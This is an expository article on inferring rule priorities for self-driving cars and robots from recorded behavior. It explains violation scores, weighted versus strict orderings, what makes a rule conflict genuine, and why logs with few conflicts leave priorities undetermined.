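# The scarcity of genuine rule conflicts in recorded behavior, and how rule priorities are learned despite it

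## Rules, priorities and what counts as a genuine conflict

Rule priorities determine which rule to break when a person or machine cannot follow both. A driver who crosses a solid line to avoid a child ranks the rule against hitting people above the rule against crossing the line. A guest who interrupts a phone call to report a kitchen fire ranks warning people of danger above not interrupting. People hold many such rankings without writing them down, but engineers who build self-driving cars and household robots need explicit ones. They either choose a ranking themselves or try to infer one from recordings of what people do.

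Rule priorities are hard to infer from recorded behavior because on an ordinary day people can follow all the rules at once. A drive in which no rule had to be broken is consistent with nearly any ranking. Conflicts distinguish one ranking from another, but recordings seem to contain few of them. How few depends largely on what counts as a conflict, and researchers use the word for different things.

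### A van, a cyclist and three rules

A delivery van has stopped in the right-hand lane of a two-lane road with a solid center line. A cyclist has stopped beside it, on the side nearer the center line, to talk to the driver. A car comes up from behind, and the oncoming lane is empty as far as anyone can see. Three rules apply to the car: stay on its side of the road, keep at least 1.5 m from the cyclist, and make progress, which here means passing the van within 30 seconds.

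Temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time, can express these sentences as formulas. It starts from statements about a single moment ("the car is on its own side") and adds the operators G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, use "until" in a rule that a household robot must not talk to a person until that person has stopped talking. The van scene needs only "always" and "eventually".

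| Rule | Formula | Violation score |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on your side | G (whole car on its own side) | farthest reach over the line, in meters |
| Keep clearance | G (gap to cyclist at least 1.5 m) | largest shortfall from 1.5 m, in meters |
| Make progress | F, within 30 s (car past the van) | meters still missing at the closest approach |

A violation score measures how badly a trajectory (the car's path together with its timing) breaks one rule. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, define a rule as a function that gives each possible outcome such a score, from zero for full compliance upward. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, suggest a score of 1 m for a car that strays at most 1 m into the left lane. A graded score leaves something to minimize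 when the car has to break the rule. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues count the time above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed, rejecting a simple yes-or-no score.

Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for continuous quantities such as distance, has a standard way to score behavior against a rule. The score for an "always" rule comes from the worst moment, and the score for an "eventually" rule comes from the best. If the car must always stay 1.5 m from the cyclist and the gap shrinks to 0.5 m for an instant, the car has broken the rule by 1 m, however wide the gap was before and after. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving software, starts from this method and modifies it where it fails. For instance, once a car is entirely outside the drivable area, the portion of the car outside can't increase any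 further, so the benchmark adds a term for the car's distance from the area.

Such choices affect the rankings. Chang and colleagues compared their rankings with human preferences between pairs of trajectories, and then varied the scoring. When they judged the side of the road by the car's center point rather than its whole outline, a different trajectory ranked higher in 69 pairs. For example, a car 1.8 m wide that extends 80 cm over the center line breaks the rule if judged by its outline, but not if judged by its center point. When they added up clearance shortfalls instead of taking the worst one, the higher-ranked trajectory changed in 6 pairs.

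### Weights and strict orders

The driver behind the van has three options worth comparing. The car can wait, 15 m short of the point beyond the van. It can swing wide, which leaves the cyclist the full 1.5 m but takes the car 2.7 m over the center line. Or it can pass close, which leaves the cyclist only 0.5 m and takes the car 1.7 m over the line. The car can't pass without crossing the line, because the van and the cyclist leave too little room.

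One way to choose between trajectories is to multiply each rule's score by a weight and add the results. For example, a meter of missing clearance could count 10, a meter over the line 4 and a meter of missing progress 1. The alternative is to rank the rules strictly, with clearance first, then side, then progress, and to compare two trajectories on a lower rule only if they tie on every rule above it.

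| Option | Clearance | Side | Progress | Weighted cost | Place in strict order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| Swing wide | 0 | 2.7 | 0 | 10.8 | 2 |
| Pass close | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0 | 16.8 | 3 |

Both methods rank the rules in the same order, but they disagree about what the car should do. The weighted sum counts each meter over the line four times as much as a meter of lost progress, so 15 m of lost progress outweighs 2.7 m on the wrong side. Under the strict order, no amount of lost progress outweighs even the smallest crossing. A side weight above about 5.6 would make the two methods agree in this scene, but a car standing 30 m short would need a weight above 11. No fixed weight reproduces the strict order as long as the lower-priority rule's score can grow without limit.

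Small weights can add up to unintended priorities. Kasenberg and Scheutz give their simulated vacuum-cleaning robot a weight of 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for preventing injury to humans. When the robot finds broken glass, it can vacuum the glass and damage itself, for a penalty of 200. It can also interrupt a phone call to warn the person and then leave the glass on the floor forever, for a penalty of about 104. Nearly all of the 104 comes from the cleaning duty, because the calculation discounts each later time step by 1 percent, and a weight of 1 that runs on forever then sums to 100. With a discount of 0.1 percent it would sum to 1,000, and the robot ought to damage itself to keep the floor clean, which is hard to foresee from the weights 1 and 200 alone. Kasenberg and Scheutz mention strict ordering as an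 alternative for later work.

Weights can be made to behave like a strict order. Chang and colleagues use a measure that counts each rule only as kept or broken and gives it the weight 2^m, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. In the van scene the weights are then 4, 2 and 1. Waiting gets a penalty of 1, swinging wide 2 and passing close 6, which matches the strict order. But because the measure ignores degrees, a tire on the center line now gets the same penalty as a whole car in the oncoming lane.

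Strict orders also have a drawback. If followed literally, the order in the table would keep the car behind the van all afternoon. Most drivers would find this silly, which is a reason to rank progress higher or to doubt that people's priorities are strict.

A rulebook, introduced by Censi and colleagues, combines violation scores with a priority order that may leave some pairs of rules unranked. If the designer puts progress first and leaves clearance and side unranked against each other below it, waiting now comes last and neither way of passing beats the other. Censi and colleagues work through a nearly identical scene, in which a car can stop behind an obstacle, squeeze past it within the lane, or take one of two trajectories that cross the lane boundary. Squeezing past is the best option when lane keeping ranks above clearance, but reversing those two rules puts it behind both boundary-crossing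 trajectories and ahead of only stopping. Predicting what the car will do therefore requires knowing the order of those two rules as well as the scores.

### When no available trajectory keeps every rule

Scores and orders can rank trajectories whether or not the rules conflict. Censi and colleagues deliberately use "no concept of infeasibility", so even if every outcome is terrible, the car has to take the least terrible one. This is sensible for steering a car, but it leaves out whether the driver could have kept every rule, which is the most important thing to know when learning priorities from a recording.

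So the definition has to include feasibility. A situation is a **genuine conflict** if every trajectory the car could physically drive, given its position and speed at a chosen starting moment, has at least one violation score above zero. Xiao and colleagues list the kind of limits that determine which trajectories are possible, such as maximum acceleration, maximum braking and how fast the steering can move. The van scene qualifies because waiting violates the progress rule and every way of passing crosses the line. The conflict is between making progress and staying on your side of the road. Clearance matters only once the car passes, when giving the cyclist more room means moving further into the other lane.

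Xiao and colleagues describe a case in which a pedestrian walks into the lane and the car cannot avoid a collision, stay in its lane and hold the minimum speed all at once. Their controller first tries to satisfy every rule, and relaxes rules by priority only when that fails. If it finds a trajectory with all scores at zero, this proves that there was no conflict. A failed search is weaker evidence that there was one, because a controller that computes one short time step after another could steer into a dead end that a planner that looks further ahead would have avoided.

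Kasenberg and Scheutz, who write about norms rather than rules, start with a definition from the logic of obligation, under which two norms conflict when both are obligatory and cannot hold together. For planning under uncertainty, they treat norms as conflicting when no plan has any chance of obeying all of them, so that all plans tie at zero and the calculation cannot rank them. This is equivalent to having no feasible trajectory with all scores at zero when the future is fixed, but not when it is open. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the van and the cyclist will leave within ten seconds. A driver who waits then has a 5 percent chance of keeping all three rules, so by the probability criterion there is no conflict when the driver decides. But if the van stays for an hour, a researcher with the recording will find that the driver could not have kept all three. Researchers who count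 conflicts in logs have this kind of hindsight, so they will tend to find more conflicts than the drivers faced.

The definition also counts some cases with only one rule as conflicts. In one of Kasenberg and Scheutz's simulations, a robot's only norm is that all rooms are always clean. Whatever the robot does, it violates this norm, because a human keeps making messes and the battery runs down. There is no second norm for this one to conflict with, so there is no priority to learn. The conflicts useful for learning priorities are those in which the agent could have kept each rule if the others had not applied.

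Many rule violations don't involve a conflict. A driver who drifts over the center line on an empty road while reading a message commits an unforced violation, because the driver could have stayed in the lane. Xiao and colleagues use this idea in a pass-or-fail test that rejects a trajectory if they can find a controller that violates the prioritized rules less. The test also rejects trajectories that break a rule more than a genuine conflict requires, such as when a car goes 3.4 m over the line although 2.7 m would have given a cyclist full clearance. A learner given only trajectories can easily conclude that the distracted driver ranks some other rule above staying on the right side of the center line.

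Other apparent conflicts disappear when one reads the whole rule. Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* that German traffic regulations generally forbid crossing a solid line but allow it in certain situations, for example when something blocks the lane. The full rule is closer to "always (on your own side, or the lane is blocked)". Under that rule, the car that swings wide around the van has all three scores at zero. Bogdoll and colleagues, however, give their driving software the short version, G(in_lane), and cut the penalty for leaving the lane to a tenth when the car approaches an obstacle. Their software therefore treats the maneuver as a conflict to be resolved, although the regulations allow it as an exception.

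Comfort raises a different difficulty because there is no clear point at which a ride becomes comfortable enough. Chang and colleagues score comfort by adding up acceleration and changes in acceleration, so any car that pulls away from a traffic light scores above zero. If any score above zero breaks a rule, nearly every trip is a genuine conflict between comfort and progress, even though drivers are just trading a little of one for a little of the other. A threshold, such as a maximum rate of braking, makes comfort a rule that drivers can keep, but the choice of threshold then largely determines how many conflicts there are.

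### The rule list and the clock

Whether a situation counts as a conflict depends as much on the choice of rules as on the choice of thresholds. Without "make progress" on the list, the driver can sit behind the van with every score at zero. If the time limit is ten minutes instead of 30 seconds, there is no conflict when the van leaves after five. Kasenberg and Scheutz write that normative conflicts are more the "norm" than the exception in everyday life. They give no count, and a count would mean little without a list of the norms considered.

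Whether a conflict is genuine also depends on when the scene starts. Suppose the progress rule is dropped again, a rule against hitting the van is added, and the car is 10 m from the van, doing 50 km/h. Even with hard braking, at 7 m/s², it needs about 14 m to stop. Whatever the driver does now, the car hits something or leaves its side of the road, so the conflict is genuine. Two seconds earlier the car was about 38 m away, and the driver could have stopped comfortably short of the van without breaking any rule. Censi and colleagues describe a similar scene, which starts when the car is already going too fast to stop for an obstacle ahead and has a double solid line to its side.

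If the driver has kept every rule so far, and we treat everyone else's movements as fixed, the driver's options can only shrink as time passes. So unless a conflict was there from the outset, there is a last moment when the driver could have avoided it. A clip that starts after that moment shows a genuine conflict, while a longer clip of the same drive shows an unforced violation by a driver who slowed down too late. Both labels are correct, and the late swerve still tells us something about what the driver would rather hit or cross. But two researchers who cut the same log differently will report different numbers of conflicts.

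### Two recorded cases

Chang and colleagues open with two incidents from public roads as examples of conflicting objectives. In Austin, a scooter rider in the bike lane fell into the road in front of a driverless Waymo car, and the car swerved into the lane to its left. According to Chang and colleagues, the car could not both avoid the rider and keep its lane. That may well be true, but the press reports do not settle it. FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on video*, which relies on a post by Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov, describes the fall, the swerve and the miss but gives no speed or distance. MotorBiscuit, a car news site, puts the rider a couple of car lengths ahead shortly before the fall, which would be 9 or 10 m. Braking at 8 m/s², a car needs about 5 m to stop from 20 mph and about 11 m from 30 mph, not counting reaction time. Whether the car could have stopped in its lane therefore depends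 on its speed and on exactly where the rider landed.

Whether this case counts as a conflict also depends on which rules are on the list. The car came close to the oncoming lane but did not enter it, so it kept the rule about staying on the correct side of the road. It broke the lane-keeping rule, which Chang and colleagues score by the time a car spends outside its current lane, and which drivers break whenever they change lanes. Without that rule on the list, there was no conflict, because the car avoided the rider and, as far as anyone can tell, kept every other rule.

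The other incident, in which a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, is a weaker candidate. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, called it a "tiny trolley problem" in his talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), after the philosophers' puzzle about whom a runaway trolley should hit. He argued that entering the oncoming lane is normally bad and that one could add a separate rule about avoiding puddles, but that the right choice also depends on whether a car is coming and whether one could see it. In an earlier post, reported in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he described the oncoming lane as empty.

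The Tesla could presumably have slowed down and driven through the water, which would have kept it on its own side and moving forward. At low speed, it would also have produced little of the acceleration and jerk by which Chang and colleagues measure comfort. Unless the puddle was deep enough to be dangerous, entering the oncoming lane was an unforced violation or, more charitably, a brief trip into an empty lane in exchange for a better ride. The case is a genuine conflict only if the rules include both "avoid puddles" and "make progress".

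The incident also fits badly with a strict order. Chang and colleagues rank comfort at the bottom of their default order, well below staying on the correct side, so by that order the Tesla chose wrongly, though they offer it only as a baseline that users can adapt. A weighted sum can account for the choice, and so can a rule with an exception for empty lanes in plain view. Elluswamy goes further and concludes that such decisions cannot rest on independent rules, and that a network trained on human driving will pick up human values instead. The puddle is weak evidence for this, because a recording of a person making the same detour would show that he dislikes puddles when the other lane is free, but not what he gives up when it is occupied.

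## Why behavior without conflicts does not reveal priorities

To infer priorities from a recording, one compares how probable the recorded behavior would be under different weights. This probability, as a function of the weights, is called the likelihood. Weights that make the recording more probable become more credible. If the likelihood is flat (the same for all weights), the recording does not favor any of them.

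### A driver who makes no errors

Suppose a driver always takes the trajectory with the lowest cost, measured as a weighted sum of rule-violation scores, and picks at random when several tie. A trajectory that keeps every rule costs zero whatever the weights are, and nothing can cost less, so the driver takes such a trajectory whenever one is feasible. If there are 20 of them, each has a probability of 1 in 20, whether clearance from cyclists weighs ten times as much as staying on your side of the road or a tenth as much. The probability of a year of such drives is the product of the probabilities for each drive, so it doesn't depend on the weights either.

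Driving without violations does not reveal a strict order of the rules either, because a trajectory with a violation score of zero on every rule ties for first place under every order. Ten rules have 3,628,800 possible strict orders, and a year of driving without violations is equally probable under each of them.

Driving that breaks no rules shows that the rules matter to the driver, but not how much each one matters. If a rule had no weight, trajectories that broke it would score the same as those that didn't, and the driver would sometimes break it. In a genuine conflict, every option breaks some rule, and the weights determine which option is least bad.

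A learner can therefore imitate a driver perfectly without knowing the driver's priorities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for inferring preferences from behavior, restates a 2004 result by Abbeel and Ng. Matching an expert's totals on the features that determine the reward is enough to imitate the expert, but it does not determine the weights on those features. Here the features are violation scores, and a compliant driver's totals are all zero. Software that also keeps them at zero will match the driver on every ordinary road, and its priorities will affect its behavior only when rules conflict.

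The review also cites a 2022 proof that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments guarantee transfer to new ones. But variety alone doesn't reveal the errorless driver's priorities if the driver can follow every rule in every environment.

### A driver who sometimes slips

Real drivers make errors, and the usual way to allow for this is a Boltzmann model. The driver chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(-cost), so higher-cost options are less likely but never impossible. Suppose there are two candidate drivers, which we consider equally likely before seeing any data. The clearance-first driver has a weight of 2 per meter of missing clearance and 1 per meter over the center line. The side-first driver has these weights swapped.

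In an ordinary scene, a car passes a cyclist in a wide lane. The driver can keep both rules with zero penalty, come a meter too close to the cyclist, or drift a meter over the line. The exponentials of the negative penalties, in that order, are 1, 0.135 and 0.368 for the clearance-first driver and 1, 0.368 and 0.135 for the side-first driver. Each set adds up to 1.503, so both drivers keep the rules with probability 1/1.503, or about 67 percent. A thousand compliant choices therefore shrink both likelihoods by the same factor and leave the odds between the two drivers at 1:1.

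Now suppose the cyclist swerves out so late that the driver must either come a meter too close or go a meter over the line. The clearance-first driver crosses the line with probability 0.368/(0.368 + 0.135), or 73 percent, and the side-first driver does so with probability 27 percent. The ratio of these probabilities is e, about 2.7. If the driver crosses the line, the probability of the clearance-first hypothesis rises from 50 to 73 percent. After five such crossings, the odds in its favor are e^5, about 148:1. Each conflict resolved the other way divides the odds by e, so four crossings and one close pass would give odds of about 20:1.

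The thousand compliant choices cancel out only because the driver could break either rule equally easily. On a road with a barrier in place of the center line, only the clearance rule is at stake. The clearance-first driver then complies 88 percent of the time and the side-first driver 73 percent. Each compliant choice therefore multiplies the odds that the driver puts clearance first by 1.2, and a thousand of them would seem to settle the question.

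However, this result is unreliable because the assumed weights are too small in either order. Both hypotheses predict well over a hundred slips in a thousand scenes, and the driver made none. If all the weights are ten times as large, the thousand compliant choices move the odds from 1:1 to only about 1.05:1, while a single conflict multiplies them by e^10, or about 22,000. As the driver becomes more reliable, compliant choices provide less evidence about the ranking and a single conflict provides more.

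### What an unforced violation is worth

In the Boltzmann model, an unforced violation gives as much evidence about priorities as a conflict does. Suppose the driver in the wide lane drifts over the line although both rules could be kept. The clearance-first driver does this 24 percent of the time and the side-first driver 9 percent, so the ratio is again e. If the model is right, one could learn priorities from a log with many small slips and no conflicts.

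*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) proves that in some simple decision problems, perfectly rational behavior gives no information about a person's reward, while Boltzmann behavior identifies it completely. The proof concerns the exact probability of each action, which a learner could only estimate from many observations.

They also simulated a driver merging into traffic under four different reward settings. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it behaved much the same under all four, and the learner gained only 0.004 of the 1.386 nats of information needed to tell them apart. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, it drove off the road to overtake whenever the reward gave speed enough weight, and the learner gained 0.696 nats, about half the amount needed.

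But slips are informative only if they become rarer as the weight of the broken rule rises. A driver who drifts over the line while reading a message may do so just as often whether he ranks the side rule high or low. If so, the drift is equally probable under both hypotheses and should not change the odds between them, but a learner using the Boltzmann model would still multiply those odds by e.

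Chan and colleagues simulated people who made systematic errors, such as looking only a few steps ahead. When the learner treated these errors as Boltzmann noise, its estimates could be worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its prior. The learner often did much better when it assumed the right type of error, even if it got the degree wrong. The study used only simulated people, partly because researchers can't choose a real person's irrationalities or look up that person's true reward, and they can't do either for the drivers in a driving log.

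Temptation can also obscure priorities, because the frequency of slips reflects a rule's weight minus the temptation to break it, while priorities depend on the weight alone. Suppose that crossing the line saves a driver effort worth 2 on the cost scale, and that this driver's weights are 2 for clearance and 3 for side. The net costs of breaking the two rules are then 2 and 1, the same as for the clearance-first driver with nothing to gain. The two drivers slip at identical rates, so we cannot tell them apart from any number of ordinary drives. In a conflict where crossing the line saves no effort, however, the clearance-first driver crosses 73 percent of the time and the tempted driver only 27 percent.

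How easy a rule is to break has the same effect. If there are ten ways to drift over the line and one way to come too close to the cyclist, drifting is ten times as common when both are penalized equally. A temptation of 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) would produce the same ratio.

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, partly correct for how easy a norm is to keep. Their method searches for norms that explain a demonstrator's behavior, and scores each candidate by the demonstrator's violations minus those of an agent acting at random. If random behavior would mostly keep a norm, the demonstrator's compliance adds little support for it. But a random agent isn't tempted to break norms, so the subtraction doesn't account for how tempted the demonstrator was. They also use the score to find norms, not to rank them.

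### What decides the ranking instead

If the recorded drives are equally likely under either ranking, Bayes' rule returns the prior. A designer who starts 90 percent sure that the clearance rule ranks above the side rule will still be 90 percent sure after a thousand drives without a conflict. Her confidence may be sensible, since there are good reasons to value cyclists' safety above lane markings. But the ranking then comes from her, and it would be misleading to say that the software learned it from drivers.

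Many methods don't state a prior and still return a single answer. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) report that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from what they call the feasible set, which contains all rewards that fit the data equally well, and then plan as if it were the true reward. Other methods choose deliberately. For example, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the true reward has a simple structure, such as being zero almost everywhere.

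More conflict-free data may not help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that a family of rewards yields the same behavior, however rich the data. Writing the rules down in advance removes much of this ambiguity because only their weights remain to be learned, but conflict-free data do not determine those weights.

A default can also produce a ranking that looks learned. The 2022 survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* calls the inference of rules from demonstrations ill-defined because more than one set of rules can fit them. It describes a method that learns penalties for leaving the road, driving on the opposite side and running traffic lights. The method uses a max-margin loss, which adjusts the penalties until the demonstrated trajectory scores better than the alternatives by a set margin.

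Suppose a driver loses 20 seconds behind a slow truck rather than pass it against traffic, and 5 seconds at a red light rather than run it. Measured in seconds and ignoring any margin, the penalty must be above 20 for driving against traffic and above 5 for running the light. Both choices trade time against a rule, but they give only lower bounds on the penalties, which aren't enough to rank the rules. If the software picks the smallest penalties that fit, as is common, it will make driving against traffic four times as bad as running a light, only because the truck delayed the driver four times as long.

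### Inverse norm conflict resolution

In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) present a method that takes a set of norms and observed behavior and works out the norms' weights. Their earlier planner did the reverse, using norms with given weights to work out what a robot should do. A learner needs conflicts to work out the weights, but conflicts also make the norms themselves harder to learn, because the behavior may be a compromise between them. Kasenberg (2018) notes this difficulty in an overview of the work, *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*. The inverse method avoids it by requiring a list of candidate norms from the start.

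The method first needs a violation score, which Kasenberg and Scheutz call violation cost. They count how many time steps one would have to delete from a trajectory for the norm to hold, with later steps counting slightly less. A robot that spends two steps in a forbidden cell has a score of about 2. They concede that how bad it is to violate a real moral norm probably doesn't depend mainly on how long the violation lasts. A car that drives on the wrong side of the road for ten seconds would score far worse than one that hits a pedestrian, because the collision lasts only an instant.

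Next, the method summarizes the demonstrations by listing, for each situation that occurs in them, every action the demonstrator took at least once. A situation includes any history the norms depend on. The method treats all the listed actions as equally permissible, so an action taken once in a hundred visits counts as much as one taken the other 99 times. This is reasonable under the paper's assumption that the demonstrator makes no errors, but with a human driver, the method would treat even a single mistake as permissible.

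The method compares this summary with a Boltzmann policy that favors actions with a low expected weighted cost. A constant β sets how strongly it favors them, and at the value of 150 used in the test, the policy makes almost no errors. The method uses the Boltzmann form for mathematical convenience, because it changes smoothly with the weights and avoids zero probabilities, which would make the comparison undefined.

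The comparison uses relative entropy, the sum of P log(P/Q) over the actions, where P is the probability of an action in the summary and Q its probability under the Boltzmann policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy gives less probability to what the demonstrator did. The method adds up these values over the situations the demonstrator is likely to reach, discounting later ones, and situations missing from the demonstrations add nothing to the total.

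Finally, the method uses projected gradient descent to search for the weights that minimize this total. It takes a small step in the direction that reduces the total fastest, moves the result to the nearest set of weights that are nonnegative and sum to one, and repeats. The sum is fixed because multiplying all weights by a constant doesn't change which action is best. A norm's weight tends to go up if the Boltzmann policy would violate that norm more than the demonstrator did, and down if it would violate it less.

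Without conflicts, the demonstrator violates no rules. Once the weights are large enough to make violations improbable, the policy violates almost none either. The difference between the two is then close to zero, so the search stops near wherever the weights happen to be.

### The grid test

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a 3-by-3 grid. A simulated agent starts in the bottom-left cell and has two norms: always be in the good cell, at the top left, and never be in the bad cell, which lies between the start and the good cell. Each move succeeds 80 percent of the time and otherwise takes the agent in another direction. The agent faces a trade-off in every episode because the direct path takes two moves but goes through the bad cell, while the detour through the center takes four.

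What the agent does depends on the ratio of the bad-cell weight to the good-cell weight. Below about 1.82, it goes straight through the bad cell. If there were no failed moves or discounting, this boundary would be exactly 2, because the detour adds two steps outside the good cell and avoids one step in the bad cell. Between 1.82 and 9.5, the agent goes through the center cell. Between 9.5 and 14, it takes the longer path along the right-hand side to avoid the center cell, where a failed move could push it into the bad cell. Above 14, it no longer goes to the good cell, because even there a failed move can push it down into the bad cell.

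They chose one pair of weights from each range and used their planner to generate ten episodes of ten steps each. They gave the learner the two real norms plus two distractions, "never be in the good cell" and "always be in the bad cell".

| Agent's behavior | True weights (good, bad) | Recovered weights | True ratio | Recovered ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.668, 0.332 | 1 | 0.50 |
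| Through the center | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Along the right side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 | 11.5 | 11.0 |
| Gives up on the good cell | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 | 15.7 | no finite value |

In the first three cases, the recovered weights produce exactly the demonstrator's policy, even in cells where the learner never saw the demonstrator act. In the fourth case, the learner put the missing 0.066 on "never be in the good cell". It inferred a slight preference for avoiding that cell when the demonstrator slightly preferred being there, so the learner's policy was wrong in some cells. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that β was too low.

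This test was about as easy as possible, because the learner's model was the same planner that generated the demonstrator's behavior, and every episode contained the trade-off in question. The method is also not ready for real robots, because its reported running time grows exponentially with the number of norms.

Even under these conditions, the learner recovered only a range of possible weights. In the first case, the true weights are equal, but the recovered ones differ by a factor of two. This happens because the path is the same whenever the second weight is less than 1.82 times the first, not because of a flaw in the search. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 fit as well as 0.668 and 0.332, so a path straight through the bad cell doesn't show which norm has the larger weight.

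### Where the interval matters

The remaining uncertainty about the weights is harmless until a new conflict arises in which the right choice depends on which weights are correct. Suppose the agent now has three bad cells in a row between itself and the good cell, with a detour that again takes two extra steps. Suppose also that moves always succeed and later steps count as much as earlier ones. With the true weights, the detour adds a step penalty of 2 × 0.5 = 1 and avoids a bad-cell penalty of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the demonstrator would take it. With the recovered weights, the detour adds 2 × 0.668 = 1.34 and avoids only 3 × 0.332 = 1.00, so the learner goes straight through the three bad cells, even though it copied the demonstrator perfectly on the original grid.

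Showing the learner the original grid another thousand times would not help, because an errorless demonstrator would do the same thing each time. One demonstration in the new scene would narrow the range of possible ratios. If the demonstrator takes the detour, the ratio must be above 2/3, and with the earlier upper limit it lies between 0.67 and 1.82. Lazzati and Metelli describe this more generally. Each new piece of feedback has its own feasible set, and the learner keeps only what all the sets have in common. Kasenberg and Scheutz likewise expect more varied demonstrations to give more accurate weights, and suggest that an agent could pose new dilemmas itself. If priorities are strict, the learner needs much less evidence, since a single conflict between two rules settles their order. Nine conflicts could then rank ten rules, if each happened to involve a different pair of neighbors in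 the ranking.

Lazzati and Metelli also propose a way to act before the interval is narrow. The learner considers every set of weights that fits the data and picks the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. In the scene with three bad cells, going straight could be up to 1.23 worse than the detour, and the detour could be up to 2 worse than going straight. The learner therefore goes straight, which is 0.5 worse than the detour under the true weights. The calculation limits the possible loss even when the choice is wrong, and it shows when the data are insufficient for the decision.

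### What later methods changed

Some later methods infer a ranking from demonstrations by adding an assumption. In *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2022) assume that people do best at what they care about most. They measure how well each demonstration satisfies each rule, rank the rules satisfied by a wide margin above those barely satisfied, and average over the demonstrations. This needs no conflicts, but it does require at least one demonstration that keeps every rule. In their user study on simulated driving, the learned orders matched those that participants gave, so the assumption may have some truth to it. Still, a driver who leaves a cyclist 4 m on an empty road may do so because the space is free. The order also depends on how one converts meters of clearance and seconds of delay to a common scale.

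Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, attach weights to the parts of a temporal logic formula so that, whatever the weights, a trajectory that violates the formula never scores better than one that satisfies it. To learn from demonstrations, they propose choosing the weights, within fixed bounds, that give the demonstrated trajectories the highest total score. If every demonstration satisfies the formula, raising a weight can never lower this total, so setting all the weights to the upper bound is always an optimal answer. The resulting ranking is again a default, in this case a tie between all the weighted parts.

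Their experiments, however, use comparisons and rankings of trajectories rather than demonstrations. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022), which infers strict priority orders, also relies on stated preferences.

Other researchers have focused on learning the rules themselves, and their methods tend to discard evidence about priorities. In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) search freely for temporal logic constraints that expert trajectories satisfy and other trajectories violate. A candidate constraint that even one expert trajectory violates gets a score of zero. If a driver crosses a solid line once to avoid a child, the method must drop "never cross the solid line" or find a version with an exception that covers the crossing.

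*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for faulty sensors by letting the learner assume that up to a fixed number of entries in each recording are wrong. But if the car crossed the line only briefly, the learner can treat the crossing as a measurement error, keep the rule without any exception, and miss the only conflict in the recording.

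## How often rules conflict in recorded behavior

How much one can learn about priorities from a recording depends mostly on how many genuine conflicts it contains. Researchers have published rates for rare scenes, rule violations, and safety-critical events such as crashes and near misses, but any of these can occur without a conflict.

| What one can count | Example | Could the driver have kept every rule? |
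|---|---|---|
| Rare scene | A flock of birds crosses the road | Usually, by slowing down |
| Safety-critical event | A driver reading a message stops just short of the car ahead | Yes, by watching the road |
| Rule violation | A driver goes 50 km/h on an empty street with a limit of 45 | Yes, by driving slower |
| Genuine conflict | A van blocks the lane beside a solid line | No, the driver must cross the line or lose too much time |

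A single event can fit every row. If a motorcyclist falls in front of a car that can't stop in time, the scene is rare and dangerous, and the driver will break a rule whatever she does. The van scene, however, is neither rare nor dangerous. Conflicts like it could be far more common than crashes, so we can't infer how common conflicts are from crash rates.

### Rare scenes and dangerous events

*Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Waymo team picked out 11 kinds of rare scenario from 6.4 million miles of driving logs, which together made up 0.03 percent of the data. These include birds crossing the road and an out-of-control motorcycle. A driver can usually slow down for birds, but the motorcycle may force her out of her lane. Genuine conflicts could therefore make up a large or small share of the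 0.03 percent, and everyday conflicts like the one with the van may not be in it.

Deaths are far rarer. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put the rate of fatal crashes at about one per 100 million miles for a self-driving car as safe as a human driver. In California in 2021, self-driving cars had about one disengagement (when the software or the safety driver ends automated driving) per 50,000 miles.

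Liu and Feng call the difficulty that rare events cause in machine learning the "curse of rarity". Training software improves a neural network through small adjustments. It calculates the adjustment that would improve performance on each example, then averages these adjustments over many examples. Liu and Feng assume that the adjustments from ordinary driving average to zero, so that the network can learn about safety only from the few critical events. But the individual adjustments from ordinary driving aren't zero, and their noise obscures the adjustments from the critical events.

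Liu and Feng also prove a lower bound on this effect. Suppose critical events make up a proportion ρ of the data, and the adjustments are about as large in ordinary driving as in critical events. Then the variance of the average over all the data is at least 1/ρ times what it would be with the ordinary adjustments set to zero. If ρ is one in a million, an example they give, a learner that can't tell critical events from ordinary ones would need at least a million times as much data to reach the same precision.

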